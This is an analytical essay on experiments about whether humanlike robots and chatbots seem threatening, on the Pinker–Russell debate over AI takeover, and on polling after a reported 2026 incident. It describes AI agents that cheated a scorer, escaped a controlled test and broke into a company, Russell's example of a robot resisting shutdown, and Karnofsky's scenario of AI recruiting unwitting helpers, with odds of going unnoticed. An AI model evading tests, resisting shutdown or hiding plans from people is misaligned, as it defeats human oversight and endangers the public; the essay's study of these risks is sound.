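In the first study, 182 Italians each saw pictures of one robot. On a scale from 1 to 7, they expected the most damage from androids (3.23), less from humanoids (2.62) and the least from mechanical robots (2.19). The difference between humanoids and mechanical robots, which is the most relevant to the asymmetry claim, was not statistically significant. All three averages were below the midpoint of 4, so on average people disagreed that the robots would do damage. In the second study, 51 students rated all three types. The order was the same, all the differences were significant, and the average for androids (4.16) was just above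 the midpoint.

These averages combine people's ratings of four different worries: whether the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, whether it could damage relations between people, whether someone could easily use it for evil, and whether it would soon control humans. Only the worry about control clearly suggests that the robot has a goal of its own. A robot that someone uses for evil may only be carrying out that person's plans.

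Ferrari and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out why androids seemed worse. This method estimates how much of the difference between the robots runs through some other rating, such as how human they look. They numbered the types 0, 1 and 2, from mechanical to android. Each step up raised the rating of human appearance by 1.84 points. When they compared people who had seen the same type of robot, each extra point for appearance went with 0.39 points more expected damage. The part of the difference that runs through appearance is therefore about

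1.84 × 0.39 ≈ 0.72 points per step.

Expected damage rose by only 0.51 points per step in total. Appearance can therefore account for the whole rise, leaving about −0.2 for everything else about the robots, an amount that could easily be due to chance. (The paper prints this last figure as 0.20, but the other figures require a minus sign.)

The role of appearance is less certain than the calculation suggests. One of the three statements about appearance was that the robot "looks too much like a human", which is a complaint as well as a description. People who dislike a robot have a reason to agree with that statement, so part of the link between appearance and expected damage may come from the wording.

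In the second study, the researchers asked more directly whether each type of robot blurred the boundary between humans and machines. Androids scored 4.47, compared with 2.72 for humanoids and 1.73 for mechanical robots, and these ratings accounted for part of the difference in expected damage. Ferrari and colleagues compare androids with impostors, who harm a group by passing as members of it, but an android could do this kind of harm without intending to deceive anyone.

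### Does a mind make the robot worse?

If perceived threat depends on the goals people attribute to machines, androids should seem more threatening than other robots because they seem more able to plan and act. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that attributing a mind to the robots did not explain the difference, but perceived experience is the only measure of mind for which they report this test. Perceived agency, which is closer to having goals, rose from mechanical robots (2.50) to humanoids (2.89) to androids (3.17). Expected damage rose in the same order, so perceived agency could explain some of the difference.

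The first study's results for men and women are some evidence against this. Men attributed less agency to the mechanical robots than to the other two types, while women attributed about the same agency to all three. But women expected more damage from robots than men did (2.91 compared with 2.44).

In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested agency as well as experience. They ran three studies with 55, 60 and 67 people, mostly young women who took part for course credit through Radboud University. Everyone rated pictures of 12 robots of the same three types. In all three studies, the threat to human distinctiveness accounted for the differences in expected damage. The robots' looks in turn accounted for the threat to distinctiveness in eight of the nine comparisons between types.

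Agency and experience explained the threat to distinctiveness much less reliably than looks did. In the last two studies, which included both, agency helped to account for the threat in three of six comparisons and experience in only one. This counts against the fourth step. Planning is part of agency, so if goals were the main reason some robots seem more threatening than others, agency should have explained the differences at least as reliably as looks.

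The case is not conclusive, partly because Müller and colleagues used this analysis to test whether agency explains the blurred boundary, not whether it directly explains the expected damage. Within each type of robot, people who attributed more agency to the robot tended to expect more damage from it. All six correlations were positive, ranging from 0.13 to 0.37, and four were statistically significant. Even in the strongest, agency ratings accounted for only about 14% of the variation in expected damage. Some of that could come from people who give high ratings to everything, or from people who become worried about a robot and then decide that it must be able to plan.

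Müller and colleagues suggest that people may have found it hard to imagine that a robot in a photograph had a mind. Their samples were also small enough that they could have missed a modest effect of agency.

As with Replika, a high agency rating doesn't show what goals people attribute to the robot. To test the fourth step properly, researchers would have to ask people what they think the robot is trying to do and whether it would hurt anyone in order to do it.

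The fourth step therefore seems wrong for threats to human identity, because a robot with no goals can make people less sure what distinguishes them from machines. It could still be right for the fear that a machine will deliberately harm someone. None of the robot studies measured that fear separately, although a few of their questions relate to it.

### A face on a screen

In *Does the Goal Matter?* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021), participants found a character on a screen more threatening than a physical robot. At Uppsala University, 45 people saw Furhat, a robot head that projects a face onto a mask from inside. They also saw a virtual agent, which was a computer-generated head with the same face, and a film of the robot. Each displayed happiness, anger, fear and other emotions.

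On a five-point scale, people rated the virtual agent as the most threatening (2.10), followed by the physical robot (1.84) and the filmed robot (1.72). Only the difference between the virtual agent and the filmed robot was statistically significant. Making the face more or less human had no clear effect on how threatening the agent seemed. People rated a filmed human as less threatening than the artificial agents.

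The study by Perugia and colleagues is slight evidence against the idea that a robot's body makes it more threatening than software, but it is a poor test of what people fear from either. The researchers were studying whether people copy facial expressions, and they took their questions about threat from a questionnaire on uncanniness and likability. The answers may therefore reflect eeriness more than expected harm. All three ratings were low, and the robot, Furhat, is only a head, so it had no arms for people to worry about.

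The virtual agent also had a face that looked at people and expressed anger, so although it was software, it was very unlike a trading program. The result suggests only that removing a machine's body doesn't necessarily make it less threatening if it keeps its face.

### Advisers that seem human

A human-like design can also make people less cautious. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) describes an online experiment with 1,256 people on how risky it seemed to follow advice from an AI system that supports financial decisions. The system's designs varied in how human-like they were.

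People who found the adviser more human trusted it more, and people who trusted it more saw less risk in its advice. Reani and colleagues distinguish *cognitive trust*, the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, from *affective trust*, the feeling that it is warm and cares about the person it advises. Both helped to lower perceived risk. When an adviser seemed more human, people who knew little about finance found it more competent and its advice less risky, but people who knew a lot found its advice riskier.

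The researchers assigned people to adviser designs, but they analyzed how human the adviser seemed to each person, which they could not assign. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may describe it as more human for that reason. A name or a friendly writing style can also make an adviser seem human, so the result isn't evidence about faces alone.

If the result is right, people who know little about finance are the most likely to relax because an adviser seems human. They are also the least able to notice bad advice. The asymmetry claim predicts too much fear of humanlike machines, but with this kind of risk, seeming human could leave people with too little fear. An adviser can be dangerous without having a hostile goal, because it could recommend a terrible investment while trying to help.

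Other experiments have had mixed results. Reani and colleagues describe one by Aubel and others in which the perceived risk of dealing with a banking agent did not rise or fall steadily as the agent looked more human. In another, Kim and McGill put human eyes on gambling machines. The eyes made people see more risk if they felt they had little power, meaning control at that moment, and less risk if they felt powerful.

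The gambling machine experiment may be more relevant to the fourth step than the financial advice experiment. The eyes might make a gambling machine seem to have a will of its own. Gamblers might then expect to beat the machine if they feel in control and to lose to it if they feel powerless. On this explanation, a machine that people think has a goal seems threatening only when they doubt that they can stop it. This is speculative, since feeling powerful could also change how people judge risk without changing what they think of the machine.

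### Pictures of AI and the words around them

Most people learn about AI partly from the news, where pictures of robots often illustrate articles about software. If humanoid robots look threatening, such pictures might make people warier of AI in general. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of pictures in a survey of 1,936 American adults.

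Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a hopeful sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems, some read an alarming one about dangers that could end humanity, and others read both or neither. Independently of the text, people saw Amazon's Echo speaker with the Siri logo, two friendly-looking humanoid robots, the menacing AIs of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. They then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

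The pictures had no significant effect on average. The text had a small effect, with scores averaging 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the alarming one. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read only the definition.

Pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when people read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) when they read the alarming sentence and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI may be unsure what a picture implies without text to help them interpret it.

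The gap between 2.70 and 2.22 exaggerates the effect, because these are the highest and lowest averages among 16 combinations. With about 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone. The statistical test across all 16 groups still found that the effect of the pictures depended on the text, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support.

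Support is also an indirect measure of threat, because someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may want more public money for research on it. Even so, the lack of an average effect is some evidence that a picture of a humanoid robot doesn't by itself turn people against AI.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In one, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then used a chatbot. Those who read the progress version reported less fear of AI, which was linked to a better opinion of the chatbot.

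Half of the participants talked to "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm manner, and half to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and a terse style. Kai gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, which indirectly improved their ratings. But participants had reported their fear before they met either chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether Kai's face made AI more or less frightening.

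In the other experiment, 862 people only read about a chatbot. They trusted AI more when the article described the chatbot as precise and objective. A human manner may help more when people talk to a machine than when they read about one.

Press images of AI may also be less dominated by robots than critics believe. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from articles about AI published in six German newspapers and magazines in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's launch. People appeared more often than robots, and the researchers found no marked mismatch between the articles' topics and their images.

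Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier counts of what images of AI show, and the results seem to conflict. Zhai and colleagues used software to sort images from a website that collects AI news, and found that robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Kong found people in 72% of the *New York Times*' images about AI and 85% of those in *China Daily*. But when those images showed an application of AI, it was usually a humanoid robot.

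Kong's results suggest how both sides could be partly right. An article about an AI company can carry a photograph of its chief executive, which adds to the count of people but doesn't depict AI. Critics who say that journalists depict AI as a robot are talking about images meant to depict AI, so a count of all images can't refute them. Counting either group of images doesn't measure how they affect readers.

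### When a face raises or lowers the threat

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different dangers. Ferrari and Yogeeswaran asked about what robots might do to humanity or to people's jobs, while Reani asked about the risk of taking one piece of advice. A person could think androids are bad for humanity and still trust a chatbot with a friendly face to invest her savings.

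People seem to find a human-looking machine more threatening mainly when they might mistake it for a person, especially if they also hear that it can outperform them. This applies much more to androids than to the plainly mechanical humanoids in these studies, which caused only slightly more concern than robots without a human shape. "Humanoid robots" is therefore too broad a term for this part of the asymmetry claim. Human-like design seems to lower perceived risk when a machine offers help that people lack the knowledge to judge. This evidence comes from chatbots, and robots might differ.

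None of these studies compares a humanoid robot with background software, which people know only through its effects. Each comparison removes one of the humanoid's cues but leaves others. Ferrari's mechanical robots had no human features, but they had bodies and moved around. The voice assistants in Bingaman's pictures had no faces, but people talk to them. Perugia's virtual agent had a face but no body.

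Such a comparison would be hard to make fairly, because participants would need a description of the program and, as the studies of text suggest, its wording could affect how threatening the program seems. Researchers could address this by also varying the goal described. Suppose a machine decides who works which shifts in a warehouse. Some participants could read that a humanoid robot announces the shifts each morning, and others that a program sends them by email. Half of each group would also read that the machine is trying to cut the wage bill as far as it can, and the other half that it repeats a fixed rota.

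If the fourth step is right, people who learn about the wage bill should see the robot and the program as more threatening to livelihoods, and the robot's body should add little once they know the goal. If human distinctiveness matters instead, the robot should seem more threatening than the program whatever its goal, but mainly in answers about human identity, and mainly if it could pass for a person. The group that reads about the emailed rota would be most useful for learning about background software, because its members could guess only from the shifts whether the program has a goal.

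## What these findings mean for judging AI risk

The warehouse experiment could show what makes a scheduling program seem threatening, but not whether people fear it too much or too little. To conclude that people misjudge the risks of AI, we also need to know how dangerous AI really is. Writers who disagree about that danger often explain each other's views psychologically. Some think people fear AI because they imagine human motives in software, while others think people are calm about it because they look for a body or a villain, though AI could be dangerous without either.

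### Two explanations of what other people believe

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks fear of an AI takeover is a kind of projection. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he accused those who fear it of attributing "alpha-male psychology" to intelligence itself.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
2. Humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive.
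3. Engineers design AI systems, so these systems need not have any such desire.
4. People who expect an intelligent machine to seize power are assuming that it would want what an ambitious man wants.
5. Their fear is therefore no reason to expect a takeover.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book, Pinker compares the fear of robots to worrying that jet planes will one day carry off our cattle because they fly better than eagles. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* suggests that if humans had evolved from elephants, they might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance, because female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

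*Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025) also blames projection, but concedes that AI systems that imitate people and absorb human knowledge might come to seek power as some people do. This is a problem for the third premise, because a language model trained on human writing could pick up human motives, or a good imitation of them, without having evolved.

Other researchers argue the opposite, that staying calm about AI risk is a mistake. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against expecting an AI to have a human psychology. One of his examples was old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman, as if an alien would share human tastes. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), make other parts of the case.

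1. A machine can be very good at bringing about an outcome without a body, feelings or human motives.
2. Most outcomes are easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the machine off.
3. A capable machine with a badly chosen goal could therefore gather resources and resist being switched off, without any desire to dominate.
4. People look for a robot or a villain, and relax when they find neither.
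5. Their calm is therefore no reason to think AI is safe.

Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Tegmark calls the worry about robots a myth, because a dangerous intelligence would need only an internet connection.

Both sides think intelligence and goals are separate, and both accuse their opponents of anthropomorphism. They disagree about whether a machine would seek power only if power were a goal in itself. Pinker may well be right that machines won't share the ambitions of male primates, but that doesn't answer Russell's argument that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

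Pinker has a separate reply to examples like Russell's, which uses the case of an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He argues that engineers would test such a system before giving it control, and that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people had meant. The testing argument depends on how careful engineers are in practice. His other argument conflicts with his own first premise, since a system could understand what people want without wanting it too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected to fail if the scorer caught them cheating, so they apparently understood the rule they were trying to get around.

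### When the cause of a belief matters

Explaining where a belief came from can discredit it only if the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose a woman meets an android and feels that she is in danger. If 80% of people would feel this way about a dangerous android and 80% would feel this way about a harmless one, her feeling is no evidence either way. If only 40% would feel this way about a harmless one, her feeling doubles the odds that the android is dangerous. If she had put the chance at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), it would rise to about 18% (odds of 2 to 9).

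If she later learns that the feeling is worthless as evidence, she should go back to her earlier estimate of 10%, not to zero, because discounting her fear doesn't give her evidence of safety. Similarly, a man who feels safe around a server because it has no face should stop relying on that feeling, but he hasn't learned that the server is dangerous.

The cause matters even less to someone who has other evidence. A woman might start worrying about AI because of a film and later read METR's account of the Hugging Face attack. The film explains her interest but has no bearing on what the agents did. Freire and colleagues take a similar view of goal attribution. They worry about chatbots but don't conclude that every psychological description of an AI system is wrong.

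Neither argument includes evidence of how many people hold their beliefs for the suspect reason. The research on chatbot users gives some support to the idea of projection, and Levin's experiments with computers give some to the idea of false calm. But none of these researchers asked participants whether they expected an AI catastrophe, so we can't tell whether either habit affects that belief.

The best-known writers don't fit their opponents' descriptions, either. Russell's argument doesn't require a power-hungry machine, and Pinker's calm has reasons other than computers' lack of faces. In 2015 he argued, among other things, that progress in AI was slow and that engineers would build in safeguards as they went along. Some of his reasons look weaker now. In 2018 he could write that no program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory. The July 2026 attack was not a takeover, but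 the agents got out of a controlled test, so its safeguards had failed.

Pinker told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that people who fear a new technology imagine the worst case without the countermeasures that would arise in the real world. This is a fair criticism of many predictions, and companies did take countermeasures in 2026, but they took many of them after the break-in. Waiting until after the first accident is tolerable only if people can recover from it.

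### Could software do great harm without a body?

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues in detail that AI wouldn't need a body to defeat humanity. He imagines AI systems about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The computers that trained one such system could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it. The copies could make money, break into other computers, and persuade, pay or threaten people to do physical work for them. A rich investor can already have a factory built in a country she has never visited, and the AI systems would act through people in much the same way.

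The strongest reply found is Pinker's from 2018, before Karnofsky wrote. Pinker argued that an AI that wanted power would be an "impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI with a design for a faster chip still needs a factory, a great deal of energy and materials from around the world.

Naam's point is a good objection to the idea that an AI could improve itself almost instantly. It is less of an objection to Karnofsky, who expects people to cooperate. The disagreement is then about whether the helpers would notice what they were helping with. Suppose a plan needs 30 people, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of becoming suspicious and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is

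0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

If each of them sees only a routine order for parts, and the chance of suspicion falls to 1%, the plan goes unnoticed with probability

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Pinker argued similarly in 2015 that an evil genius would need accomplices who were all loyal, competent and discreet. His argument works well for plans that look like crimes, but badly for plans that look like ordinary business.

Hacking may not require any helpers. The Hugging Face attack showed that programs without bodies can break into a real organisation, but it is weak evidence for Karnofsky's larger claim, because breaking into one company is far less than overpowering everyone who might respond.

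### Harm without a goal

The AI in Pinker's dam example floods a town in pursuit of its goal. A much simpler program with no goal of its own could flood the same town. For example, a script that opens the gates whenever a sensor reads "too high" would keep opening them if the sensor stuck at that reading, and the flood would do the same harm to the people downstream.

The goal matters once an engineer intervenes. If she closes the gate by hand and cuts its power, the script can only repeat a command that no longer works, but a system that plans might open a second gate. Knowing whether a machine has a goal therefore helps people estimate how hard the harm would be to stop. It is much less useful for estimating how likely the first flood is or how many houses are in its path.

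People can also use software to do harm even when the software has no harmful goal. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about people using AI to do harm.

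A well-informed person would also give these answers if misuse were the greater danger, and there is no agreed estimate of either danger to compare them with. The answers therefore don't by themselves show that the public needs a human villain.

### The reaction to the 2026 attack

How people reacted in the months after July 2026 is a rough test of the asymmetry claim, because software with no face had by then broken into a real company. If people need a face or a body to take a threat seriously, they should have reacted weakly.

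Many people inside the industry reacted strongly. Employees of AI companies wrote an open letter, and Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions a researcher at Anthropic who publicly quit because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but according to Axios its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it doesn't count as a reaction.

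President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) attributes this to his concern that China would gain an advantage. He has also called the warnings a hoax. Neither position suggests that he overlooked the agents because they had no faces.

The clearest comparison of public opinion comes from Quinnipiac, which asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). The figure was 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and 53% that September, after the attack. Nearly all the change came before the attack, and the small drop afterwards could easily be chance.

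Gallup (2026) also found that concern was rising before the attack. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in a 2026 survey that finished in May. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 36% in August and 39% in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, but both readings came after the attack, and the rise is no larger than the September poll's margin of error.

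A question about daily life is a poor way to measure reactions to an attack on a company that most people have never dealt with, so these figures are weak evidence that the public hardly reacted. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in October, asked about particular dangers. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. More people therefore saw a high risk in hacking, which software can do without a body and had just done, than in mass job losses.

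The question about hacking has no earlier result, so Americans may have been just as worried about hacking in June. If they were, the attack only confirmed what they already expected, and a small change in their overall opinion of AI would be reasonable.

### Extinction and the top two issues

In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reasonably takes this to mean that a majority believe there is a risk. But people can be concerned about a risk they consider small, and questions about its size get different answers. In a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

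In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, before the attack, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). By comparison, the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger, who was warning the public about the danger, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The poll question had no such deadline, but anyone who calls extinction "likely" probably has a figure well above 10% in mind. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't see a threat in software without a face.

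The same poll also contains the best evidence that people react weakly. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI, and these people made up a quarter of all voters. This resembles Gilbert's account of climate change, in which people know about a danger without feeling alarmed.

But voters may also leave out problems they don't expect politicians to solve. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, was mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. His priorities could reflect helplessness as much as a failure to notice the danger.

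### Why the polls can't settle it

Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which, he said, robots came back and killed everybody. If many people think of that film when a pollster asks about AI, the software isn't entirely faceless to them, so their concern doesn't show that they can fear a program without imagining a robot. But the earlier experiment with pictures of film villains found no effect on average, which is some reason to doubt that such images matter much.

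Headlines about "rogue" agents may have a similar influence, because the word suggests a character who has turned against his masters. Quinnipiac's press release begins with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. That sentence was written for readers of the results, not for respondents, but many respondents had probably seen the phrase in the news.

A bigger problem is that several of the polls took place in mid-September, soon after current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone and the heads of AI companies had called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news about those calls. Any increase in concern could be a response to worried human experts rather than to the agents.

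Worry about AI also depends on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Both groups had heard about the same faceless software, so its lack of a face can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

Concern about AI also rose and fell before the attack. In an early YouGov poll, 46% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs reports YouGov's figure for late 2024 as 36% of adults, and YouGov found it rising again during 2025. Because concern was already changing, researchers would need many polls from before and after July to isolate the effect of one event.

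Even perfect polling could not test the asymmetry claim, because there was no break-in by humanoid robots at a similar company that summer to compare with. We therefore can't know whether the public would have reacted more strongly to machines with faces.

### Checks to apply to a machine

A reader can make part of that comparison herself by describing the same behaviour with and without a face. Suppose a robot with a face blocks the exit of a care home at night and tells residents to go back to bed, while in another home a program keeps the exit locked. If the robot seems sinister and the lock seems sensible, she can look for a difference in what they do. There may be one, since the robot could knock somebody over. If she finds none, she is probably reacting to the face.

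The same check works on wording. "A rogue agent escaped" could become "a program connected to a computer it had no permission to use". The plainer sentence can also mislead if it leaves out that the program tried four other routes first, so her version should keep everything the program did and remove only the words that make it sound like a character.

She can then ask what the machine does when something blocks it. If a nurse props the exit open, a scripted lock will keep sending the same signal. A system that aims to keep residents inside might lock the inner door or call a guard. One obstacle isn't conclusive, because a system with that goal may have no other way to pursue it, so it helps to find out what options it had.

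She should estimate the harm separately, preferably before she decides what goals the machine has. The obvious danger with the lock is a fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that a care home has a serious fire once in 200 years and that the lock fails to open in one fire out of ten. Residents of any one home would be trapped about once in 2,000 years. If 20,000 homes use the same software, residents would be trapped in one of them about ten times a year. The calculation is the same whether or not the lock has a goal. But if the system also looks for new ways to keep residents inside, she should expect more deaths in each fire, because the staff would have to find a door that it hadn't already locked.
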